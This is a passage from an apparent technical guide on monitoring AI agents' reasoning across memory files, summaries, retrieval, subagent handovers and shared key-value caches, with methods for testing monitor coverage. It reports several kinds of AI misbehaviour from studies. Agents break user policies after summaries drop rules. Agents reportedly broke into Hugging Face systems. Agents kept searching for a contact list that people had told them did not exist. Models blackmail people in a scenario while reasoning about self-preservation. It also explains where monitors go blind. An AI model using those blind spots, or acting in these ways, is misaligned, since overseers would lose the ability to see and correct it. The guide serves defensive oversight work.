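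The summariser mattered more than the agent in those tests. GLM, one of the models, broke the policy in 53% of runs when it continued from a DeepSeek summary, but every agent that continued from a GLM summary broke it in only 7% to 13% of runs. A company that switches to a cheaper summariser may therefore change its agent's behaviour even if the agent itself stays the same.

However, a lost rule isn't behind every violation. In the runs Salle and colleagues studied, cheating began before the first summary.

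A monitor that receives only the agent's current context also lacks the rule. It would see an agent deleting emails after a user typed "continue", and no instruction forbidding it. The monitor needs the original instructions, even when the agent no longer has them.

### What summaries add

Summaries can also contain rules that nobody gave. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) gave small open-weight models office and coding tasks with a separate ledger of what they were allowed to do. On new tasks, 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of another's contained a restriction that the record didn't support. False permissions were rarer, at 0.1% and 1.3%. These are minimum figures because two AI readers checked only the summaries that a rule-based filter had flagged.

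In one case, a manager approved renaming a folder and then withdrew the approval. According to the summary, he had approved it on one condition, and the agent renamed the folder in two of four reruns. When Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral text, the agent stopped renaming the folder. Across two sets of reruns, the same edit cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 out of 120. Chu pooled those sets after seeing the results, and in a later set the drop was only from 17 to 11 out of 48.

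Many invented restrictions started as guesses. In 46 of 64 cases from the development tasks, the agent's earlier reasoning had linked the action to approval, often tentatively, as in "I might need approval". The summary then stated the guess as a requirement. A monitor that reads only the summary can't tell this invented requirement from a real rule.

Vague instructions made this more likely. When Chu replaced "Some actions need approval" with a one-sentence explanation of where such requirements come from, the share of summaries containing unsupported restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks. The agents still asked for required approvals about as often as before.

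### A separate model that decides what to remember

Some systems give this work to a second model. *MemoBrain* (Qian, Cao and Liu, 2026) describes a small memory model that runs beside the main one and turns each completed piece of work into a short record called a thought. It links each thought to the earlier ones it depends on, forming a graph of the whole task. When the main model's context reaches a set limit, such as 32,000 tokens, the memory model rewrites the graph, and the main model continues from the result.

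| Operation | When it happens | What remains | What disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming a thought | After each piece of work | The subproblem, the information used and the outcome | Tool calls and raw results |
| Folding | A subproblem has a definite result | One summary of the conclusion | The steps that led to it |
| Flushing | A step failed, or later work replaced it | A short record of the attempt | The details |

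In one example, the graph condensed 17,268 tokens of reasoning into 482, a cut of 97%. The design raised one model's accuracy on 830 difficult search questions from 51.9% to 60.4%. The memory model mostly works in parallel, so it adds almost no delay on tasks of up to 128,000 tokens.

But folding can change how certain a conclusion sounds. One task required finding out whether a researcher had published an article in 2012. Several searches found no sign of one, but the memory model folded them into a summary that described the possibility as "conclusively ruled out". The main model then had only the summary to reason from, and a monitor on its CoT would have seen sensible reasoning from a false premise.

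The memory model therefore needs its own row in the component map. Its developers trained it to fold and flush thoughts in ways that improve later reasoning, rather than to keep what a reviewer needs. A monitor should receive the thoughts before and after each rewrite, along with the original work.

### What the search doesn't return

A retrieval store keeps the original words, but the agent sees only a few of them. A common method uses an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software does the same with the query and scores each passage:

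similarity = (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q_d p_d) / (length of q × length of p)

Here q and p are the lists for the query and the passage, and the length of a list is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. With two numbers per list, a query of (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 against a passage at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.6 against one at (1, 0). The software returns the few passages with the highest scores.

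That cut-off is a decision that can determine the outcome before the model writes anything. Suppose the billing agent searches for "invoice rounding" and gets the top five passages, the last with a score of 0.82. An old report headed "Credit note one cent short" scores 0.81, so the agent never receives it and can't reason about it, though it would have led the agent to the refund code. The reasoning in the agent's CoT may be perfect for the five passages it did receive. Zhou and colleagues say that a system that misses the right record behaves as though it had never remembered it.

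Bad ranking is hard to notice. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes how the part of a memory system that learns what to retrieve can stop working for months without anyone noticing, because the system keeps returning plausible memories. To catch bad ranking, the harness can log the 20 passages just below the cut-off, with their scores. It should also log the version of the embedding model, since an update can change the ranking.

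### When people can't read the memory

A retrieval index uses numbers only to find text, but vector memory stores the content itself as numbers, so there may be no text to read.

| Where the state is | Can people read it? | Can they trace an entry? | How to undo a bad entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes file | Yes | Yes, if the harness logs writes | Delete the line |
| Text summary | Yes, but not what it left out | Yes, if the original still exists | Rewrite it from the original |
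| Retrieval store | Yes, apart from the ranking numbers | Yes, if passages keep their source | Delete the passage |
| Vector memory | No | Only if the harness recorded the source | Delete the vector, if it holds one item |
| Weights updated during use | No | Hardly, because updates mix together | Return to an earlier copy |

In UK AISI's report, Taylor and colleagues warn that vector memory and changing weights could undermine oversight, and they ask developers to preserve text-based memory where possible. Researchers are already working on vector memory, and Zhou and colleagues mention one system, ENGRAM, that compresses memories into internal states. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that safety-testing a frozen model isn't enough if its weights will change during use, so an overseer would have to repeat the tests as the model changes.

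One widely available product, OpenAI's compaction service, already gives customers a memory they can't read. According to OpenAI's documentation, the service carries earlier state and reasoning forward in an encrypted item that is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable." The content may be ordinary text that OpenAI can read, but the billing company couldn't check. An earlier version of the documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, said the service kept all user messages word for word and replaced the model's messages, tool calls, results and reasoning with the encrypted item. Keeping user messages would protect many of the rules that ordinary summaries lose.

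The current documentation also suggests dropping everything before the latest encrypted item to keep requests small. A company that does this should save the readable history first. If it needs to know what the agent carries forward, its harness can write a text summary instead.

### How to keep stored reasoning in view

**The harness should log every read and write with its origin.** For Monday's note, the log would show the session and step in which the main agent wrote it, and that it came from a subagent's reply. On Thursday the harness would add that a new session had read it. A note copied from another should keep the first one's origin. The log should also record edits by people and other programs, and cover any store that several agents share.

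If someone changed the billing code on Wednesday, the harness can compare dates and mark Monday's note as possibly out of date, without interpreting the note or the change.

An agent's own memory can't replace this log. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (2025) suggests that agents' memories could serve as a form of activity logging. These memories could add to the record, but the studies of summaries suggest they would leave out some of what an overseer needs and occasionally contain fabricated details.

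**The monitor should get the retrieved text and its source session.** On Thursday, the monitor would get the note alongside the subagent's reply and a link to the search. It could then compare the folders the subagent opened with the project's folders. The monitor should check most closely when the agent acts on an old entry and writes little reasoning of its own.

**Keep the original history after summarizing.** Salle and colleagues tested a method that saves the full history to a file before each summary and tells the agent where to find it. This didn't improve scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on one benchmark. The file is still useful to an overseer, though, and the harness can save it without telling the agent. The harness should also restore the user's rules word for word after each summary, which brought violations back to zero in the *Governance Decay* tests.

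**Spot-checking by editing an entry.** Chu's method is a good model. A reviewer can restore a copy of the system to the moment just after the summary, run the agent several times with the original text, and run it again with one sentence replaced by neutral filler. Replacing a different sentence serves as a control. If the billing agent searches for uses of the rounding function only when "all safe to change" is missing, that sentence determined whether it searched.

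A spot-check can miss an effect if it edits too little of the text. When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the statements about locks in a model's reasoning, its action changed in just one pair, whereas swapping the whole text often changed it. The edit should therefore cover the conclusion and the plan as well as the fact. Removing a sentence also can't reveal the effect of what the summary left out. Some of Chu's agents kept asking for unneeded approval after the false rule was removed, probably because the summary didn't specify which target they were allowed to use.

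This is easier with some control over what enters the store. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends limiting what a system can write to memory, labelling entries by how far to trust them, setting expiry dates and reviewing entries before they become permanent. Reviewing every note would be slow, but the company could review only those that declare something safe, approved or ruled out. When an entry turns out to be wrong, someone should check what else relied on it before deleting it. *MemAudit* (2026), which proposes a way to trace harmful behaviour back to stored entries, warns that such clean-ups can also remove useful memories.

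### What it costs

Storing the text takes little space. A job of 500,000 tokens takes up about 2 megabytes, so 1,000 such jobs a day would add roughly 730 gigabytes a year. Copies of the whole system for spot-checks need far more space, so a company would probably keep them only for a sample of jobs.

The monitor's context is a tighter limit. Five retrieved passages of 400 tokens total only 2,000, but if each comes from a 60,000-token session, showing the full sources would take 300,000. The harness can instead show about 500 tokens around the point where the agent wrote each passage, which adds only 2,500, and let the monitor open the rest if something looks odd. The monitor will miss mistakes made long before the agent wrote the passage, such as skipping a folder, unless it opens the full session.

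Privacy may be the hardest problem to manage, because keeping originals means keeping customers' names, invoices and messages, perhaps for years. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) points out that audit logs themselves fall under retention rules, and that a request to erase someone's data has to reach everything derived from it. One customer's details could be in the original session, two summaries, a notes file, the retrieval index and the monitor's own log. Records of origin help the company find those copies, but they help much less once the data has been trained into a model's weights. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of memory in commercial agents, notes that reliably removing information from a trained model is still an unsolved problem.

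The company can reduce the conflict by replacing names with pseudonyms before it saves a session and by keeping each log until no note or summary depends on it. If the law requires it to delete Monday's log sooner, the company should also delete the note or have the agent check the code again. Otherwise the note's conclusion will remain after the only evidence for it has been deleted.

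## Follow reasoning into other models

When a model passes part of a job to another model, usually only the answer comes back. The second model may have written out its reasoning in plain text, but a monitor attached to the first model never receives it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that planning and deliberation are spread across several agents' contexts, so no single log contains the whole chain of reasoning.

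### What the overseer keeps and loses at a handover

| Handover | What the overseer still has | What the overseer loses |
|---|---|---|
| A main agent delegates to a subagent | The request and the reply | Everything the subagent considered, unless the harness saves its record |
| A router picks the model | The chosen model's record | Why the router chose that model |
| A summariser condenses one model's work for the next | The summary, and the original if the harness keeps it | Why the summariser left things out |
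| An outside provider's model answers | The request, the answer and sometimes a summary of the reasoning | The CoT itself |

A subagent's reasoning is the easiest to recover, because the same company usually runs both the subagent and the agent that called it, and can save both records. Many systems aren't set up to do this. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) notes that a single agent can keep a complete log of how it divided a task, but that no central record exists when several agents divide the work.

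A router is a small model or a set of rules that sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. It typically outputs only the name of a model, so there is no reasoning to read. But if it starts moving work from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, which writes down less of its reasoning, the monitor will have less to read even though neither model has changed. The harness should log the router's version, its input and the score it gave each model. The overseer should also break down the monitor's results by model, or a change in each model's share of the work will look like a change in behaviour.

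Summaries passed between models leave out the same things as the summaries an agent writes for itself, but the receiving model never had the original, so it can't detect a missing caveat.

Outside providers withhold reasoning on purpose. According to Snyk's *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now return a model's reasoning to customers as an encrypted block. Customers can't read the block, but their software can send it back so that the model continues from it. According to Pachocki, OpenAI withheld the CoT to prevent distillation, where someone trains another model on the text, as well as to protect the CoT from supervision. The provider may run its own monitor on the hidden CoT, but the customer then depends on a monitor whose scope and results it may not know.

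This can also affect the main agent. The billing company's component map lists the main agent's CoT as fully read. If the company accesses its model through one of these services, the entry should be "summary only" or "unread".

### Three reasonable changes and a double charge

The billing company's customers report that payments fail on slow connections, second instalments don't go through, and checkout is slow. The coding agent gives each problem to a different subagent, and the three subagents work at the same time on separate copies of the code.

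| Problem | The subagent's change | The reason in its CoT | Its reply to the main agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments fail on slow connections | Send the request again if no answer arrives in 10 seconds | The payment service ignores a second request with the same ID, so repeating one is safe | "Retry added, tests pass." |
| Second instalments don't go through | Give every request a new ID | Both instalments use the order number as their ID, so the service ignores the second | "Instalments fixed, tests pass." |
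| Checkout is slow | Remove a check that cancels double charges | The software sends each payment only once, and the service ignores repeats anyway | "Checkout is two seconds faster, tests pass." |

The main agent combines the three changes. The next time a connection is slow, the software resends the payment request with a new ID. The payment service treats it as a new payment, nothing cancels the second charge, and the customer pays twice. The tests still pass because none of them simulates a lost response.

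Each subagent was right about the copy of the code it had. Any two of the changes would have been harmless together. Without the new IDs, for example, the service would have ignored the repeated request. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, where harm comes from the interaction of many individually reasonable actions and no single step is decisive. They distinguish it from cases where the record is incomplete or the decisive step is hard to pick out, which better record-keeping can fix. They argue that harm from diffuse causation can only be attributed to the participating agents together. Good records still help, because the overseer needs all three CoTs to work out what happened.

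Separate monitors on the three subagents would each see a sound argument. A monitor on the main agent would see three short replies without the reasons. If it also read the combined code, it might detect that a repeated request gets a new ID, but it would have no record that two of the subagents had relied on the ID staying the same. Only a monitor with the joined record could compare what each subagent assumed with what the others changed.

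*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) makes a similar argument about harmful requests split into innocent-looking parts. A monitor that watches each subagent separately has the same limitation as one that reads a conversation one message at a time. The benchmark is about misuse, but the argument doesn't depend on anyone intending harm.

### What joining the records costs

Suppose the main agent's record is 40,000 tokens long and each of its three subagents' records is 60,000. Four separate monitors would read 220,000 tokens in total, and none would read more than 60,000. A single monitor on the joined record would read about the same total, but it would have to fit all of it into one context and connect passages that may be 100,000 tokens apart.

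The joined record contains each request to a subagent and each reply twice, once in the main agent's record and once in the subagent's. At 1,500 tokens per subagent, this repetition adds only 4,500 tokens for three subagents. Shared files can add more repetition than messages do. If all three subagents opened the same 15,000 tokens of billing code, keeping one copy would save 30,000 tokens.

With 20 subagents, the joined record grows to 1.24 million tokens, which may not fit in the monitor's context. To use fewer tokens, a model can list the changes and assumptions in each transcript in about 500 tokens, and the monitor can read all the lists, which total 10,000 tokens for 20 subagents. But that model is another summariser and may leave out the one assumption that matters, so the monitor should be able to open the full transcripts. Comparing the lists two at a time would take 190 comparisons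 and would still miss the double charge, which happened only with all three changes together.

### Monitors for ordinary failures

Much of the research on monitoring groups of agents assumes that one of them is malicious, but some deals with ordinary mistakes. *AutoRAS* (2026) proposes a way to design systems of agents that includes a monitor, which uses a language model to detect nine classes of internal failure. The paper tests four replacements for this monitor: one reads the complete log of a failed run at once, one goes through it step by step, one uses binary search, and one applies MAST, a list of 14 ways in which groups of agents fail. On general-knowledge questions, with and without an attack on the system, the original monitor gave the best balance of accuracy, robustness and cost. But question-answering scores are only indirect evidence that a monitor identified the right cause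 of a failure.

Binary search would do badly on the double charge. It repeatedly splits the log in two and keeps the half that seems to contain the mistake, but here neither half contains one. Any method that looks for a single faulty step has this problem.

*AgentForesight* (2026) tries to predict failures while the agents are still working. Its 7-billion-parameter auditor watches agents that run on stronger models. Baker and colleagues warned against training agents on such verdicts, and the *AgentForesight* researchers never do this. An early warning would be especially useful in the billing job, where someone could stop the main agent before it combined the changes.

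Reid and colleagues also describe a real case from mid-2025, in which four agents, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, were organising an event. o3 referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list was real. The agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A monitor that read only a later agent's record would have found a sensible search for a missing document. Reid and colleagues recommend recording the evidence behind a shared file as well as its origin.

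None of this work measures how many additional ordinary faults a monitor catches when it reads the joined record. The argument for joining records still rests mainly on cases like these.

### How investigators used readable reasoning

The largest public example of reading many agents' records together is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, August 2026). It examined an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, all with raw CoT, and write that they "relied heavily" on tracing messages back to the agents that wrote and read them.

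Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, says the incident was easier to understand partly because the models "communicated and reasoned in natural language". Tech Brew's *Astra’s black box problem* also reports that investigators used the written reasoning to reconstruct events. Greenblatt expects that future models may do this kind of reasoning almost entirely in activations.

Even with all that text, the work was difficult. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents, which made errors and often missed key details. They spent about $400,000 in API credits over six days. The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions, which they had to reconstruct. They understood several main parts of the story only on their last visit, after OpenAI gave them a much more complete set of transcripts.

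### When models exchange activations

Text is a slow way for models to communicate. A model has to run 500 forward passes to send a 500-token message, and the receiving model then has to process it. *Latent Cache Flow* (2026) notes that models in multi-model workflows usually communicate through text. Researchers are trying to replace the text with the sender's key-value cache.

At each attention layer, a model computes two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value. When it processes a later token, it uses the keys to find which earlier tokens are relevant and takes information from their values. It saves the keys and values in a cache so it doesn't have to compute them again. A second model that receives this cache can continue almost as though it had processed the text itself.

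The cache holds far more than the text does. The open-weight model Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, each with 8 key-value heads that store lists of 128 numbers:

numbers per token = 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 = 73,728

At 16 bits each, that is about 1.2 million bits per token, whereas a written token from Gemma's vocabulary carries at most 18 bits. Much of that capacity may go unused, but a monitor can't read any of it directly.

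*Cache-to-Cache* (2025) trains a small network to convert one model's cache into a form that a second model can use and to merge it with the second model's own cache. On average, this method was 6.4% to 14.2% more accurate than the individual models and about 3.1% to 5.4% more accurate than exchanging text, and it was 2.5 times as fast as exchanging text. Those gains are large enough to interest a company that runs many agents.

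*Cache-to-Cache* matches the sender's and receiver's caches token by token, which doesn't work when the models have different contexts, as agents with different jobs usually do. *Latent Cache Flow* avoids this problem by compressing the sender's whole cache into a block of fixed size. *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (2026) points out that training a converter for each pair of models takes a lot of compute when there are many models. Ten models that all send caches to each other would need 90 converters.

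Some pairs of models need no converter. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) passes caches directly between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, whose caches have the same shape, without any training. Copies of the same model are an even easier case, because their caches are compatible and can be shared directly, according to *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026). The billing agent's subagents are copies of the main agent's model, which is a very common way to build an agent.

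If the three subagents had sent their caches, the main agent might have noticed that their assumptions conflicted, because it would have received much more than "tests pass". The company might then have avoided the double charge, but its monitor might also have had less to read. The harness could still have saved any CoT the subagents wrote, but they would have had less reason to write one.

So far this seems to be a research method, not a feature of commercial products. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) says companies are beginning to explore such designs, and asks them to disclose whether agents communicate in activations or receive parts of each other's caches. Many services already reuse a model's cache when the same text comes up again, but that text is still in the log.

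Redwood Research warns that sharing parts of a cache could allow worrying communication with only a small increase in opaque serial depth. An overseer may not be able to detect this sharing from a depth figure, and so has to ask about it separately.

### How to keep coverage across models

The harness should label every model call with an identifier for its job and the identifier of the call that started it. Routers and summarisers need identifiers too. Reid and colleagues recommend identifying each running copy of an agent, because a model's name can't distinguish identical subagents. Every action also needs a timestamp from the same clock. Software can then put the joined record in order and remove repeated messages.

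At each handover, the harness should save the full prompt the receiving model got, including any instructions and files added automatically, and the full reply before anything shortens it. Reid and colleagues also suggest that each handover have a readable form listing the objective, the sender, the receiver, the task and the relevant context. Zhou and colleagues describe protocols that already define machine-readable contracts for delegation, so a harness can reject a reply with a missing field.

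A field for "what this change relies on" would be useful. The subagent that removed the check would have had to write "the software sends each payment only once", which contradicts the retry. The field adds perhaps 50 tokens per reply, but a model may fill it in badly, so it can't replace the full record.

The overseer can then test whether the records are complete. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random, looked for the action that produced each one, and estimated from this that their transcripts covered well over 95% of the relevant message activity. The billing company could check 100 random handovers each month for both the sender's and the receiver's records.

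For models that someone else runs, the company has to rely on a contract. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers retain certain information about agents and make it available to investigators on request. A contract could require the provider to do the following:

- keep the raw CoT for as long as the company keeps its own logs, and let an agreed investigator read it after an incident
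- name the exact model version behind each answer and any other models that contributed
- disclose whether those models exchange activations or caches, and give notice before that changes
- define the fields that the two systems exchange, since Reid and colleagues note that "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things to different organisations.

A small customer probably won't get routine access to raw CoT, given providers' reasons for hiding it. It may have more success asking the provider to run an agreed monitor on the hidden text and return the verdicts. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* calls on developers to give third parties access to CoTs and to publish four indicators, two on how natural and how faithful the CoT is and two on how effective monitoring is. Its audit found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish only some of these,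 so a customer may have to ask for the rest.

The company will still be unable to read some models' reasoning, and it should keep a dated list of those models. For each model, the list should record what the model decides, what the company receives, who can read the rest and how the company checks the result. Suppose an outside tax service uses its own model to choose the tax rate for each invoice and returns only the rate. The company can't find out why the model chose 8.25%, but it can compare a sample of the rates with the published ones. If the company can't check a decision and a mistake would be serious, it should give that decision to a person or to a model whose reasoning it can read.

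## Test whether the monitors cover the reasoning that matters

A component map shows which parts of a system a monitor reads, but not how much the unread parts matter. An unmonitored subagent might supply a minor detail once a month, or it might determine most of the fixes. To find out, the overseer has to experiment on each channel, meaning any row of the map that can carry information towards the outcome.

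Most of this testing can be done with four methods. In blocking, evaluators remove a channel and measure how much worse the system performs. In editing, they change one fact in a channel and check whether the outcome changes to match. In scope comparison, they compare monitors that see different parts of the record of the same episodes. In tracing, they plant a harmless, distinctive fact and find every place where it reappears.

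### Blocking a channel

The overseer runs the same jobs with the channel and without it:

loss = success rate with every channel − success rate with one channel blocked

For the billing agent, the jobs could be old bugs that the company has already fixed. The harness blocks any request to start the subagent and replaces the notes file with an empty one. Blocking the CoT means turning off the model's reasoning, as in a no-CoT test.

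*Can LLM Agents Learn to Test?* (2026) reports a blocking test on an agent that checks mobile apps and keeps three kinds of memory. The agent kept writing all three, but the researchers hid one kind at a time from its searches, so the test measured only the effect of reading them. With all three available, the agent passed all 12 runs. It passed 6 when its episodic memory (records of past events) was hidden, and none when either its semantic memory (general knowledge) or its procedural memory (how to do things) was hidden. The 12 runs covered only four tasks, so these numbers are rough.

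Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, emptied an agent's saved files the first time its context filled up, and success fell by 14.1 points on average. When they instead replaced the files with ones from an unrelated task, success fell by 11.5 points, so the agent had benefited from what the files contained and not just from having files to open.

A small drop in success when a channel is removed is much weaker evidence than a large one, because the model may have moved its reasoning elsewhere. A model with its reasoning turned off may write the same reasoning in a code comment and succeed just as often. In the locks experiment, too, the agent's old reasoning mattered much more once it stopped producing new reasoning. The overseer should therefore check whether comments, tool calls or saved files grew when the channel was removed. If they did, the next step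 is to block the original channel and the one that grew at the same time.

Blocking tests can also go wrong without anyone noticing. In *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, Son, Han and colleagues (2026) removed the long-term memory from a system of agents and found no detectable change in accuracy. They got this result only after correcting four mistakes, three of which had made the memory look useful.

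| Mistake | What happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The channel never worked | The system saved reasoning that nothing ever read, so both versions ran without memory | Count each use, and reject the test if the count is zero |
| Runs affected each other | In one run, the store already held an entry for all 100 questions | Search the store for the test questions before starting |
| Something else changed too | Only one version had a corrected step for reading answers. It seemed to gain 37 points, which shrank to 1 when both had it | Compare the two versions' requests, which should differ in one field, and alternate which version runs first |
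| The effect was smaller than the noise | Scores for the same setup varied by 9 or 10 points either way | Repeat the whole run several times |

Even the corrected test was a weak check of whether the memory could help, because its questions were unrelated and the system could retrieve an earlier entry for only 24% of them. The billing company should test its notes file on linked jobs, such as Monday's search and Thursday's currency change, or it may wrongly conclude that the notes have no effect.

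### Editing one fact

The overseer can use the method for spot-checking summaries on any channel, and subtract the share of runs that would have reached the new outcome anyway:

edit effect = share of runs that follow the changed fact − share that reach the same outcome after an irrelevant edit

*When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) uses this kind of control. In one test, the researchers delete the stored fact that Emma lives in Chicago, so the agent should no longer have an answer when asked where she lives. In the control, they change an unrelated record, and the answer should stay the same.

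Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, edited the memory of coding agents that had spent 30 hours controlling a character on a simulated island. One agent had noted that throwing a rock hard enough produces extra building blocks. When the researchers erased every mention of this, the agent built two towers on average instead of six, while its scores on three other tasks stayed the same. Another agent had wrongly noted that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them, and erasing that belief made its towers taller. A channel can therefore strongly influence a system and still make it worse, so the overseer should look at how much performance changes in either direction.

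Erasing a fact can also push an agent towards another method. After Cloos and colleagues removed a throwing technique from one agent's notes, the agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the island's highest point. But when the task was to put as many objects there as possible, its score rose, apparently because it went back to a slower and more reliable action. Anyone who measured only the second task would have badly misjudged the note's effect.

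### What edits to the chain of thought have shown

Researchers have applied editing tests most often to the CoT. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that small open-weight models had answered correctly, changed one step in the CoT, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Gemma-2-9B then gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks.

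Jia and Mu had edited the maths problems differently from the rest, so they also ran a matched comparison. Changing numbers in harder, multi-step arithmetic produced wrong answers 64.5% of the time. Task difficulty mattered far more than the kind of edit. On the easy problems, the model usually reached the right answer despite the altered step, so monitoring that step would have revealed little about where the answer came from. The pattern was weaker in a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and that model was better at resisting errors.

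Jia and Mu admit that no model would write such steps by itself. They compare the steps to a wrong result from a tool, a retrieved document or a subagent, which an agent has to deal with all the time. The test may therefore suit those channels better than it suits the CoT.

Larger reasoning models often detect problems in an edited chain of thought. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tried seven kinds of edit, including false facts, random characters and Wikipedia paragraphs, on nine open-weight models. The models mostly recovered, often by writing "Wait" just after the edit and correcting course. Paraphrasing the reasoning without changing its meaning did the most consistent harm. The paraphrase removed expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. Several wrote about 60% less and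 made more mistakes.

If an overseer has another model rewrite a passage to change one fact, they could mistake this effect of style for an effect of the fact. It is safer to change as few words as possible and to include a control that rewords the passage but keeps the fact.

A CoT often contains the same information more than once. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models could still recover the right answer after the researchers altered an important step, because other steps contained enough information to work it out. The overseer should therefore change every copy of a fact before concluding that the fact has no influence.

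A model might also behave differently if it suspects that someone has edited its reasoning. So far this looks like a minor problem. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models were only slightly able to detect such edits and struggled to identify what had changed.

### Resampling instead of writing the edit

Resampling avoids unnatural text by letting the model write the alternatives. The researcher cuts the CoT just before a sentence and has the model continue from there many times. Some continuations will express the same idea as the original sentence and others won't. If the two groups lead to different outcomes, the idea probably matters.

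*Thought Anchors* measured the influence of single sentences this way in 2025, and *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) developed the method further. The researchers used a fictional scenario in which models sometimes blackmail someone, and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. They tried to discourage the blackmail by adding sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other options. Sentences they wrote by hand or took from other CoTs changed the blackmail rate very little, but sentences of the same kind that the model had produced in that context had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

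A deleted idea often came back a few sentences later, so Macar and colleagues also counted how many times they had to resample before it stopped coming back. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four rounds, and removing them hardly affected the decision. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove and affected the decision more. A statement like "My survival takes precedence" may still be a useful warning, but a monitor that checked mainly for such statements would focus least on the text that decided the outcome.

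The same study explains how a hint can work through a CoT that never mentions it. The researchers took 40 such CoTs, copied the opening sentences of each into a prompt without the hint, and had the model finish. The more of the CoT they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the rate usually rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence. The answer depended on these CoTs, but a monitor couldn't have found the hint in them. Editing and resampling measure whether a channel influences the outcome, not whether a monitor can understand what it reads there.

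Hand-written edits made the CoT look less important than it was in the blackmail scenario, but they can also make it look more important than it is. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave Qwen3-4B made-up lookup questions that took two to six steps. When they changed the value in one written step, the final answer changed to match in 88.2% of cases. When they left the text alone and replaced only the activations at that step, using activations from a run in which the model had written the other value, the answer changed to match in 76.9%. The gap between the two rates was widest on two-step questions, at about 20 percentage points.

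A likely explanation is that the model treats an edited step as new information even if it hadn't relied on the original. In the blackmail scenario, however, the inserted sentences didn't fit the surrounding reasoning, and the models could ignore them. The effect of an edit is therefore a rough guide to how much the model relied on a step, and it can be too high or too low. Resampling is more reliable, but 100 continuations for each sentence of a 50-sentence CoT means 5,000 runs. The billing company would do better to resample only at the few points where the agent chooses a fix.

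### Comparing monitor scopes

To test whether a monitor would notice a problem, which influence tests don't show, the overseer gives recorded episodes to several monitors with different scopes and compares their scores. This takes fairly little compute because the agent doesn't have to run again. The comparison can also show why a scope does badly. For example, Wang and colleagues found that the looped models' final answers left out reasons that were still in the CoTs.

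*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* argues that a CoT is worth preserving only if reading it clearly improves on monitoring actions alone. If that advantage shrinks, either the CoT has become less useful or action-only monitors have improved. An overseer should record the scores for both kinds of monitoring as well as the gap between them, because only a fall in the CoT score means that evidence has disappeared.

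A scope comparison can only detect behaviour that someone has labelled. If the labels cover only cheating on tests, every monitor could miss every skipped folder with no effect on its score. Editing tests help because each edit that changes the outcome produces an episode with a known fault in a known place. These planted faults may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, so the company should also add real mistakes as it finds them.

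### Tracing a planted fact

Tracing checks whether the map of channels is complete. The billing company could copy its project, rename the rounding function to something distinctive such as "round_marigold", and give the agent a bug that involves it. Afterwards, the company would search everything the system had written for "marigold". The word should turn up in the scripts, the notes and the subagent's record. If it also turns up in an error-tracking service that another team's agents read, the company has found a channel missing from its map.

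The planted name should be new for every run, or a search will find copies from earlier runs. Where the overseer plants it also matters. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) plants fresh random identifiers in web pages that agents visit, to try to trace the agents back to their owners. Its results ranged from 90% for identifiers in file names to 24% for those in meta tags, which hold information about a page that visitors don't normally see. Renaming a function the agent has to use is therefore better than adding a remark it can ignore.

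Finding the planted word somewhere shows that the information got there, but not that it affected anything. Failing to find it proves even less, because a summary might say "the rounding function" instead of using its name, and you can't search activations or vector memory for a word. Searching by meaning can find some of the paraphrases. *Thought Anchors* (2025) matches sentences by meaning and subtracts how often a later sentence appears when the earlier one is absent. The billing company could likewise subtract how often matches appear in runs where it planted nothing.

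### A worked example with the billing agent

All the numbers in this example are invented. The company gives the agent 200 old bugs and checks each fix with tests that the agent can't see. The agent fixes 80% of the bugs when every channel is available. The company then blocks and edits each channel in turn. Each edit changes a fact that matters for the fix, such as which files use a function.

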